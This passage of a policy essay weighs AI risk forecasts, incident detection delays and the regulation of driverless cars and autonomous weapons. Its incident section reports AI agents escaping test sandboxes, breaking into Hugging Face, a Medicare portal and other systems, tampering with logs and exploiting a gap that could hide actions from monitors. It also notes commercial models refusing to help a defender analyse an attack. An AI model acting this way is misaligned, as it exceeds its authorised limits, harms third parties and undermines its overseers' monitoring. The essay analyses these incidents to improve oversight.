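Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction estimates rests on this lack of a record. They accept such estimates as an academic exercise but object to basing public policy on them, because a government that restricts what people may do has to give reasons that the public can examine. For example, if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on the number without asking how they got it.

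In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. People have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and large accidents, but none of these comparisons shows how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that trend lines have a similar problem. AI has caused so few deaths that extrapolating from them would probably produce a tiny estimate of extinction risk, and that estimate would be based on today's AI rather than the kind people fear.

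Forecasters also have no theory that lets them estimate the risk of large AI accidents from the record of small ones. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no practical record could show who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does too, except that he reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million danger. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

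This is their strongest point, and the tournament's scoring supports it. Their argument that the estimates are probably too high is weaker. They are right that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. But they also say that scoring encourages exaggeration, because one common method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen. On their account, a forecaster who doesn't know whether a risk is 1% or one in a million will therefore lean towards 1%. She should do that however she is scored, because if the two figures seem equally likely to her, her estimate should be their average, which is about 0.5%.

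Aryeh Englander, a researcher who commented on the essay, pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI is likely to increase the risk of extinction. He asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

### When a rough number is enough

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that policymakers don't need an exact figure. She thinks it is more useful to ask how much risk they will accept and which events would be signs of worse to come. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two weeks beforehand, one news site carried the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", while the forecast on Metaculus was rising from 45% to 70%. The example supports the case for forecasting, though invasions have many precedents and the outcome of this one was known within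 weeks of the forecast.

Another of her examples supports her argument better than she seems to have noticed. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. He sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says that if that happened, he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction puts the risk at one in 100,000 at least, ten times his original estimate. He would probably never have found the mistake if he had only called the risk "negligible".

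A decision may also need only the right side of a break-even point, as with the 16% at which the taxi council should switch from the full licence to the pilot. Suppose a rule that makes AI companies report accidents would do as much harm as 1,000 deaths, and would remove a hundredth of whatever risk of extinction exists. A long moratorium would remove half the risk, but by delaying new medicines it would cost 200 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, a measure is worth having if

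$$p > \frac{\text{lives it costs}}{\text{share of the risk it removes} \times 8\text{ billion}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of extinction without it. These invented figures give the following results.

| | Break-even chance | Superforecasters' median, 0.38% | AI specialists' median, 3% | AI specialists' upper quartile, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 1 in 80,000 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
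| Moratorium | 5% | Reject | Reject | Adopt |

The forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 30. They can still agree on the reporting rule but not on the moratorium, and nothing in the record shows whose estimate to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor could object that anyone who claims a 1-in-10,000 chance of an alien invasion could use the calculation in the first row of the table to demand an alien defence force. The calculation is worth doing only if there is some reason, such as a plausible mechanism, to think that the risk is above the break-even point. The claim that the rule removes a hundredth of the risk is also a guess. But the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. They mainly object to expensive restrictions, such as stopping developers from releasing models for anyone to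 download. The estimates are too far apart to settle whether those restrictions are justified.

One survey asked people who advise governments something close to the break-even question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the American national security experts it asked thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. The survey had 111 respondents, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the work. The answers also combine how likely respondents think a catastrophe is with how much risk they would accept, so an official who thinks a catastrophe unlikely but has a low tolerance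 for risk may give the same answer as one who thinks it likely and has a high tolerance.

### What would settle it

Forecasts of ordinary, repeated harm are the easiest to check. The institute's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, and the FBI will publish the actual figure. A few years of such comparisons would show whether experts can predict harm as well as they predict test scores. If they can't predict cybercrime losses a year ahead, there is little reason to trust their forecasts of rarer harms.

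The forecasts will face a harder test in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions can be scored and the MIT study's five-year period ends. If none of the catastrophes in the 18 categories has happened by then, the specialists' estimates will look too high, but by how much depends on how closely the risks are connected. Their estimates imply at most a 15% chance of no catastrophe if the risks are independent, and a chance of nearly 79% if one disaster would set off all the others. If the next survey asked for the combined probability, specialists could not later use this uncertainty as an excuse. Asking half of them for odds and half for percentages would take almost no extra work and would show how far the wording affects their answers.

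The most informative questions would be about near-term events on which the forecasts of worried and unworried people differ widely. In Hickman's example, the sceptic gives the attack on the power grid a 1% chance and his opponent gives it 80%, so one of them will be badly surprised. The 2022 tournament had too few questions like that about AI. Pairs of forecasters who disagree are probably best placed to write them.

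Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored if extinction happens, because nobody would be alive to do it. Survival to 2100 would hardly help in judging them either, because the median AI specialist gave a 97% chance that AI would not cause extinction by then, and the median superforecaster gave 99.62%.

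## Whether errors are found and undone in time

A city that can find and fix faults quickly depends less on a good forecast. Staged licences and operating limits both rely on this. In the taxi example, expanding after a year's pilot made sense only if the pilot had a good chance of revealing the fault. Nobody knows how likely a pilot is to reveal a fault in AI agents, but several automated systems have failed in public, and the dates are on record for most of them.

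The detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the moment the operator recognises it. More time passes before someone stops the system, and often more again before the people affected hear about it. If harm builds up at a steady rate $r$, then

$$\text{harm} = L + r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $L$ is the damage done before anyone could react. Suppose the hidden fault causes its 250 deaths under the full licence evenly over ten years. If the company recognises it after eleven months and stops the fleet a month later, 25 people have died. If all 250 die in one night when the mobile network fails, $L$ is 250 and quick detection saves nobody.

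### Knight Capital and Cruise

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had very little time to react to a software error. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software, but a technician had left old code on one of its eight servers. When the market opened, that server started sending unintended orders. In 45 minutes the firm made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

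According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began. Nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts. In their first attempt at a repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to fail in the same way. The exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, and Knight needed a $400 million rescue to survive.

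Cruise found out quickly about an error by one of its taxis, but its regulator did not. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, mistook the impact for a side collision, and then pulled over to the kerb, as its designers had intended for such collisions, dragging her about 20 feet. Those seconds were all $L$, since no remote operator could have reacted in time.

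The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Staff tried to play the video at those meetings but had connection problems, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department received the full video 11 days after the crash and suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later, on 24 October. Until then, cars with the same flaw were carrying passengers. Cruise later fixed the flaw by changing the software in 950 cars, but this didn't undo the woman's injuries.

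### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Agents escaped this environment, inferred that the test answers might be at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates.

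| 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm | On-call staff decided the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
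| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
| 19 July | An alarm went off about an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in | It told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

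OpenAI's detection delay was therefore eight days if measured to the alarm, or nine if measured to when the company understood what had happened. Its staff had seen the first signs about eight weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. The repair in early July resembles Knight's because staff fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the system before they understood how the agents were behaving.

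The victim, Hugging Face, was faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so within about two to four days. Hugging Face used AI to spot the attack and sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions. But safeguards that one company sets for good reasons can slow another company's repairs. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to switch to a model running on its own computers.

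OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's systems, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

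Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but it couldn't take back the four private code repositories that the agents had copied. Some of the stolen material had also passed through other companies' services, so deleting OpenAI's copies would not prove that no others remain. OpenAI reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

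### Breaches that only a later review found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. They notified the affected organisations and the outside company that helped run the tests on 27 July, and published their findings on 30 July. The response took a week, but the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three to four months.

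Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during exercises that were meant to be simulations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner meant that they did. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real computers. The registry's automatic security check removed it after about an hour, months before Anthropic's staff learned of it.

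Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic found the incidents among 141,006 test runs, six of which, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. A person reading transcripts at random would probably never have found one.

The newest of the three models stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in. An older model recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Anthropic sees some reason for optimism in this but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

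On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach during its wider review, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told the Australian government another 30 days later, on 10 September, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

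The warning was then delayed in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents that the government gave to parliament in November, reports that OpenAI sent it to a public mailbox for security tips. Staff at the agency in charge of Medicare opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the warning nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

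The damage was small. The agent read internal files and aggregate statistics and left a test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The government decided to move the data to a better-protected site. It had suspected nothing for three months, and the delay would have been the same if the portal had held medical histories.

| Case | Until the operator recognised the failure | Until the operator informed those affected or the regulator | What nobody could undo |
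|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Less than 45 minutes | Same day | Most of the trades |
| Cruise | By the next morning | 11 days for the full video | The pedestrian's injuries |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days, after the victim had found it | The copying of code and data |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 84 days | The reading of internal files |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | About 3 to 4 months | 3 days after discovery | The copying of credentials or data |

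### Pauses and a withdrawn model

Both AI companies stopped some of their work once they understood what had happened. Besides halting its evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped some training, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

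OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing separate incidents from the summer. In one, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

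The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example of staged release working as its supporters intend, because the company found the problem before release and gave up a product launch without any harm to the public.

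OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and announced this on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its own research environments. They succeeded in places, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its conclusion that the agents had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out hidden routes that are harder to exploit or that the agents missed.

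A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several further weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

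### Did correction work?

A defender of the companies can point out that nobody died in any of the AI incidents. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic began stopping tests within hours of recognising a serious breach. The two companies later gave up weeks of training in a very competitive industry, and OpenAI gave up a release. Both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behaviour, so the failures may be weak evidence about the products customers use.

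Critics can reply that live monitoring caught none of the three sets of AI breaches in time. Hugging Face caught the first, and reviews prompted by that discovery caught the other two. Most of the victims had noticed nothing. If Hugging Face had been less alert, OpenAI would probably still have found the connection, since its investigators came across the stolen credentials on 20 July. But they were looking only because agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off an alarm.

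The harm was small largely because the agents only wanted answers to a test or statistics about medical spending. An agent trying to destroy data would have had at least two days inside Hugging Face, and nearly three months before anyone in Australia heard about it. In the formula, $r$ was low, so the long delays did little harm.

The critics seem to me more convincing about detection, and the defenders about what happens afterwards. Staff stopped dangerous work quickly once they recognised the danger, but in May and June they had watched agents break the rules without recognising it. The harm came from internal testing, which is awkward for staged deployment because this first stage of release should be the safest. Companies switch off safeguards there to find out what a model can do.

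Detection may be improving. The September alarm came within 15 minutes, before the automatic stop failed, compared with eight days in July. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the calculation knowing what to look for. Its staff had also received an alert in June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test go on.

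### Failures missing from the record

All these cases come from a list of failures that somebody found, so they are not enough to calculate how often monitoring works. The list leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which makes correction look better than it is. It also leaves out many failures that staff caught in the first minute and didn't think worth publishing, which makes correction look worse than it is.

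Known delays are also disproportionately short. A public list of June 2026 incidents compiled on 1 September that year would have left out the Medicare breach, because OpenAI hadn't yet told anyone outside the company about it. An analyst who averages the delays of recent incidents will always miss the delays that haven't ended yet.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack doesn't fill this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood found about roughly 1,200 agents, including attempts to tamper with the logs that any later review depends on. But three investigators had six days on site, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the alarms that staff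 had misjudged in May and June and the discovery on 19 July.

Companies could plant harmless violations to measure how often monitors catch them and how long the response takes. If monitors catch all of 100 planted violations, then by the 3/N rule the miss rate for violations of that kind is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Each drill should continue until someone has stopped the run, since the June alert and the September stop both failed after detection had worked. Agents that try to hide their violations would be harder to catch, so the drills would need to include some.

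A second method estimates how many incidents everybody has missed. Two teams search the same records without seeing each other's results. If one finds $n_1$ incidents, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose OpenAI's team found 40 incidents and an outside team found 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total would be 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). Together the teams would have found 50, leaving about 10 that neither had seen. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams rely on similar AI monitors, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

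Outsiders would also need to know when each serious incident began, when the operator recognised it, when the system stopped, and when the people affected heard about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. If outside teams kept finding little that the companies had missed, and the delays between these events fell from weeks to minutes, the case for relying on correction would become much stronger.

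The companies currently decide how much investigators see. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The reader suggested that if companies won't agree, legislators should consider requiring this for any incident above a severity fixed in advance.

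## Whether people with different values can agree on what to do

Even if a council could detect every fault within minutes, it would still have to decide how safe the taxis must be, and its members may never weigh the deaths in the same way. Two recent attempts to set limits despite such disagreement had very different results. Britain put a safety standard for driverless cars into law and has drafted principles for applying it, though people still disagree about what the standard means. In Geneva, the 128 members of a treaty on conventional weapons met for a week in November 2026 to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. They agreed to work on rules for two more years but did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

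### Careful and competent drivers

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer.

A careful driver is a stricter standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these people drive a tenth of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times the careful driver's rate, so a fleet that matched the careful driver would crash about 29% less often than average.

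It took years to settle on the phrase "competent and careful". *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation paper on the draft principles, describes how the official law reform bodies first offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied thought the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The law reformers therefore recommended that a minister set the standard. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

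### Six workshops in three places

The government also commissioned three firms, DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research, to find out what the public thought the phrase meant. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, the small city of Stirling, and a rural part of Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and another for non-drivers. Participants looked at casualty figures, questioned an expert, discussed road incidents in groups and sorted types of evidence by how much they trusted them. They filled in surveys before and after the workshops.

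Participants agreed most about who should be in charge. Nobody suggested that companies should set the standard, and participants wanted an independent body to check the cars. When researchers asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety records. Most participants also rejected the average driver as too low a standard. They described good driving in terms of behavior, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and seldom mentioned crash rates.

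They disagreed about how good human drivers are. Most of the drivers thought most people on British roads were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The casualty figures mainly reinforced what people already believed. Those who trusted other drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, and the others thought it was high.

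They also disagreed about how much to demand of self-driving cars. One non-driver in Norfolk wanted the standard to be "excellent", while one in Leicester thought the cars deserved the same leniency as people. Some rural drivers worried that if a car followed the Highway Code rigidly, it would frustrate other drivers into doing something dangerous, but rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Code very closely.

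After the workshops, 73% of participants thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark, up from 38% before. The share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%, while the share who said no fell only from 17% to 11%.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The organisers used a diagram that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. The researchers acknowledge that the diagram may have won more support than the words alone would have. They also say the participants were not a representative sample.

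Even people who supported the benchmark could mean different things by it. One participant thought half of drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the phrase should mean the top 5%. They could all support the same law for different reasons, but might well disagree once a minister had to decide about a particular car.

### Ten principles without a number

The government published its draft principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Most of the ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave, as participants had wanted. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably, and interact safely with emergency services and with other road users, especially vulnerable ones. It should also improve safety for everyone, stay within its operating limits and suit the territory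 where it drives.

The draft sets a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that demanding one would delay cars that could save lives. It also wants to match a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the same benchmark.

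Participants had asked for measurable criteria, and one suggestion was that cars have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against a numerical target because small British trials would not produce enough data to show whether a car had met it. Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with test driving. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to approve a car.

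Instead, the department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is reasonable for mistakes that show up in ordinary driving, but not for the hidden fault in the taxi example, which behavioural tests could easily miss. The draft UN regulation would add further protection by requiring a safety case and monitoring after release, and British ministers must report on the fleet's performance every year.

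The department left out cyber resilience, the ability to explain a car's decisions, seatbelt checks, software updates and the sharing of lessons from accidents because it thinks other rules should deal with them. It considered the ability to drive without human monitoring too obvious to need its own principle.

The draft leaves the most difficult disagreement about values to the minister. In its commentary, the department says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users. The principle itself is weaker and requires vehicles only to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group. In the earlier breakdown of the taxi deaths, the full licence saved 52 lives on average, but five more pedestrians died than without the taxis. The commentary would rule that out, but under the principle someone has to judge whether five more deaths is disproportionate.

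### The case for binding rules on weapons

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. By December 2025, a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) had provisionally agreed on a definition of these systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

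About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. So did the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that people who use these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. That makes it hard to obey the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them.

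The ICRC also believes people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, takes a similar position. His office has also warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of these weapons.

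### The case against

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Their side can point out that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons, even without a special treaty. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with those laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

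Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes an earlier dispute over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. All three countries opposed the phrase. Russia called it subjective and open to different interpretations, and the United States said it was a new term that existing law did not require.

The objection has some force, because a vague rule mostly restrains the states that read it strictly. But people in Stirling made almost the same complaint about "careful and competent", and respondents to the earlier British consultation had asked what the phrase meant. Britain put it into law anyway, so vagueness alone can't explain why the Geneva talks stalled.

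### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text had been reduced to a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

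The final agreement of 21 November gives the governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Their previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The instrument's legal force is still undecided. The experts will recommend its legal form in 2028, and it could be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

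Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the agreement a missed opportunity.

### What a veto protects

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. This makes agreement difficult even when nearly everyone is willing. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be $0.99^{128}$, or about 28%. Governments often vote with their allies, so their decisions are not really independent, but a text with broad support can still easily fail. The British standard would also have failed under this rule, since 39% of respondents opposed it.

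A veto also favours whatever happens when there is no agreement. If the taxi council needed unanimity to grant a licence, the retired inspector could keep the taxis off the road by himself. In Geneva, a single state can block new rules on autonomous weapons. Developers therefore have opposite incentives in the two cases. A British car company needs approval before its cars can drive without a human monitoring them, so it loses money while ministers argue about the standard, whereas a country building autonomous weapons can continue during the negotiations.

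States can get around the veto. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to a clause in the convention that requires the UN to call a negotiating conference if a majority of members (at least 65) agree to one. In October, 163 states also supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Governments have gone outside the convention before, as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* notes, to ban cluster munitions in 2008. But a treaty restrains only the countries that join it, and the United States and Russia never joined that ban.

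### Facts, values and advantage

Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons may be disagreeing about different things. Asking what would change a government's mind is one way to tell these disagreements apart.

| Dispute | Question | What might change a government's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Can the weapon tell a soldier from a civilian? | Test results |
| Values | May a machine decide to kill someone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier? | A compromise, such as allowing it to attack only vehicles and missiles |
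| Advantage | Would a limit leave us weaker than our rivals? | Proof that the rivals are obeying it too |

The ICRC's argument about unpredictable weapons is mainly about facts. Better sensors would not resolve its objection to letting machines make life-and-death decisions, because that objection is about values. Whether existing law is enough depends on facts, values and how lawyers interpret the law.

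Governments with the same values can still fail to agree when each wants an advantage over the other. Suppose two rival countries each give a score of 4 to being the only one with autonomous weapons, 3 to neither having them, 2 to both having them, and 1 to being the only one without them. Each does better by building them, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore build them and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. They could avoid this if each could check that the other was keeping a promise not to build. That is hard with autonomous weapons, because outsiders often can't tell how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

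The evidence suggests that advantage mattered a lot in Geneva. The experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument in September, after American and Russian delegates removed a requirement for a person to check targets that AI had identified, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The final arguments in November were largely about whether to "negotiate" and whether the result would be binding. Testing a weapon's accuracy could not settle either question, and someone who only doubted that machines were dangerous would have little reason to argue about the word "negotiate".

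This is still an inference about motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, and that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. A government might also sincerely believe that existing law is enough. Løvold heard that the Russian delegates said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, which fits either explanation. The two main opponents also behaved differently, according to diplomats, who told the Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose while the American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept.

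### Why Britain got further

A shared baseline seems a weak explanation, though it is the most obvious one. British people can compare a driverless car with a human driver, but the workshops showed how much they disagree about human drivers. The governments in Geneva also had a shared baseline in the existing laws of war.

It probably mattered more that Britain had someone who could decide, whereas the convention has no one in that position. The British law reformers faced a divided public and passed the choice to a minister, who answers to Parliament.

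The people at risk from self-driving cars in Britain also have more influence than those at risk from autonomous weapons. If ministers approve a dangerous car, it will kill people who can vote. The researchers held separate workshops for non-drivers. Many of the civilians whom autonomous weapons might kill live in countries that don't make these weapons, and the organisers in Geneva excluded campaign groups and other observers from many of the discussions.

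Rivalry between countries is the other strong candidate. If Britain set a strict standard for cars, a company might launch elsewhere first, but Britain would not be exposed to more dangerous cars from abroad. A country that gives up a weapon, however, may have to face an enemy that has kept it.

The British government's conduct fits the last explanation best. It accepted a binding standard for cars but, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian, preferred a non-binding agreement on weapons. Because the same government made both choices, the difference can't be due to the lack of a body able to decide or to officials' general dislike of rules. However, the evidence about individual governments is weak. The summary also lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while Bot Mutiny describes them as calling for a strict negotiating mandate in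 October.

We can't tell from two cases which cause mattered most, because the cases differ in all of these ways at once. The causes are also connected. Countries may insist on a veto because they fear that being outvoted would leave them weaker than their rivals. Researchers could learn more from cases that resemble one of these two in some ways but not others.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
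|---|---|---|
| The draft UN regulation on automated driving | The cars and the benchmark | Many governments have to agree |
| The protocol on blinding lasers | The convention and its consensus rule | Armies had not come to rely on the weapon |
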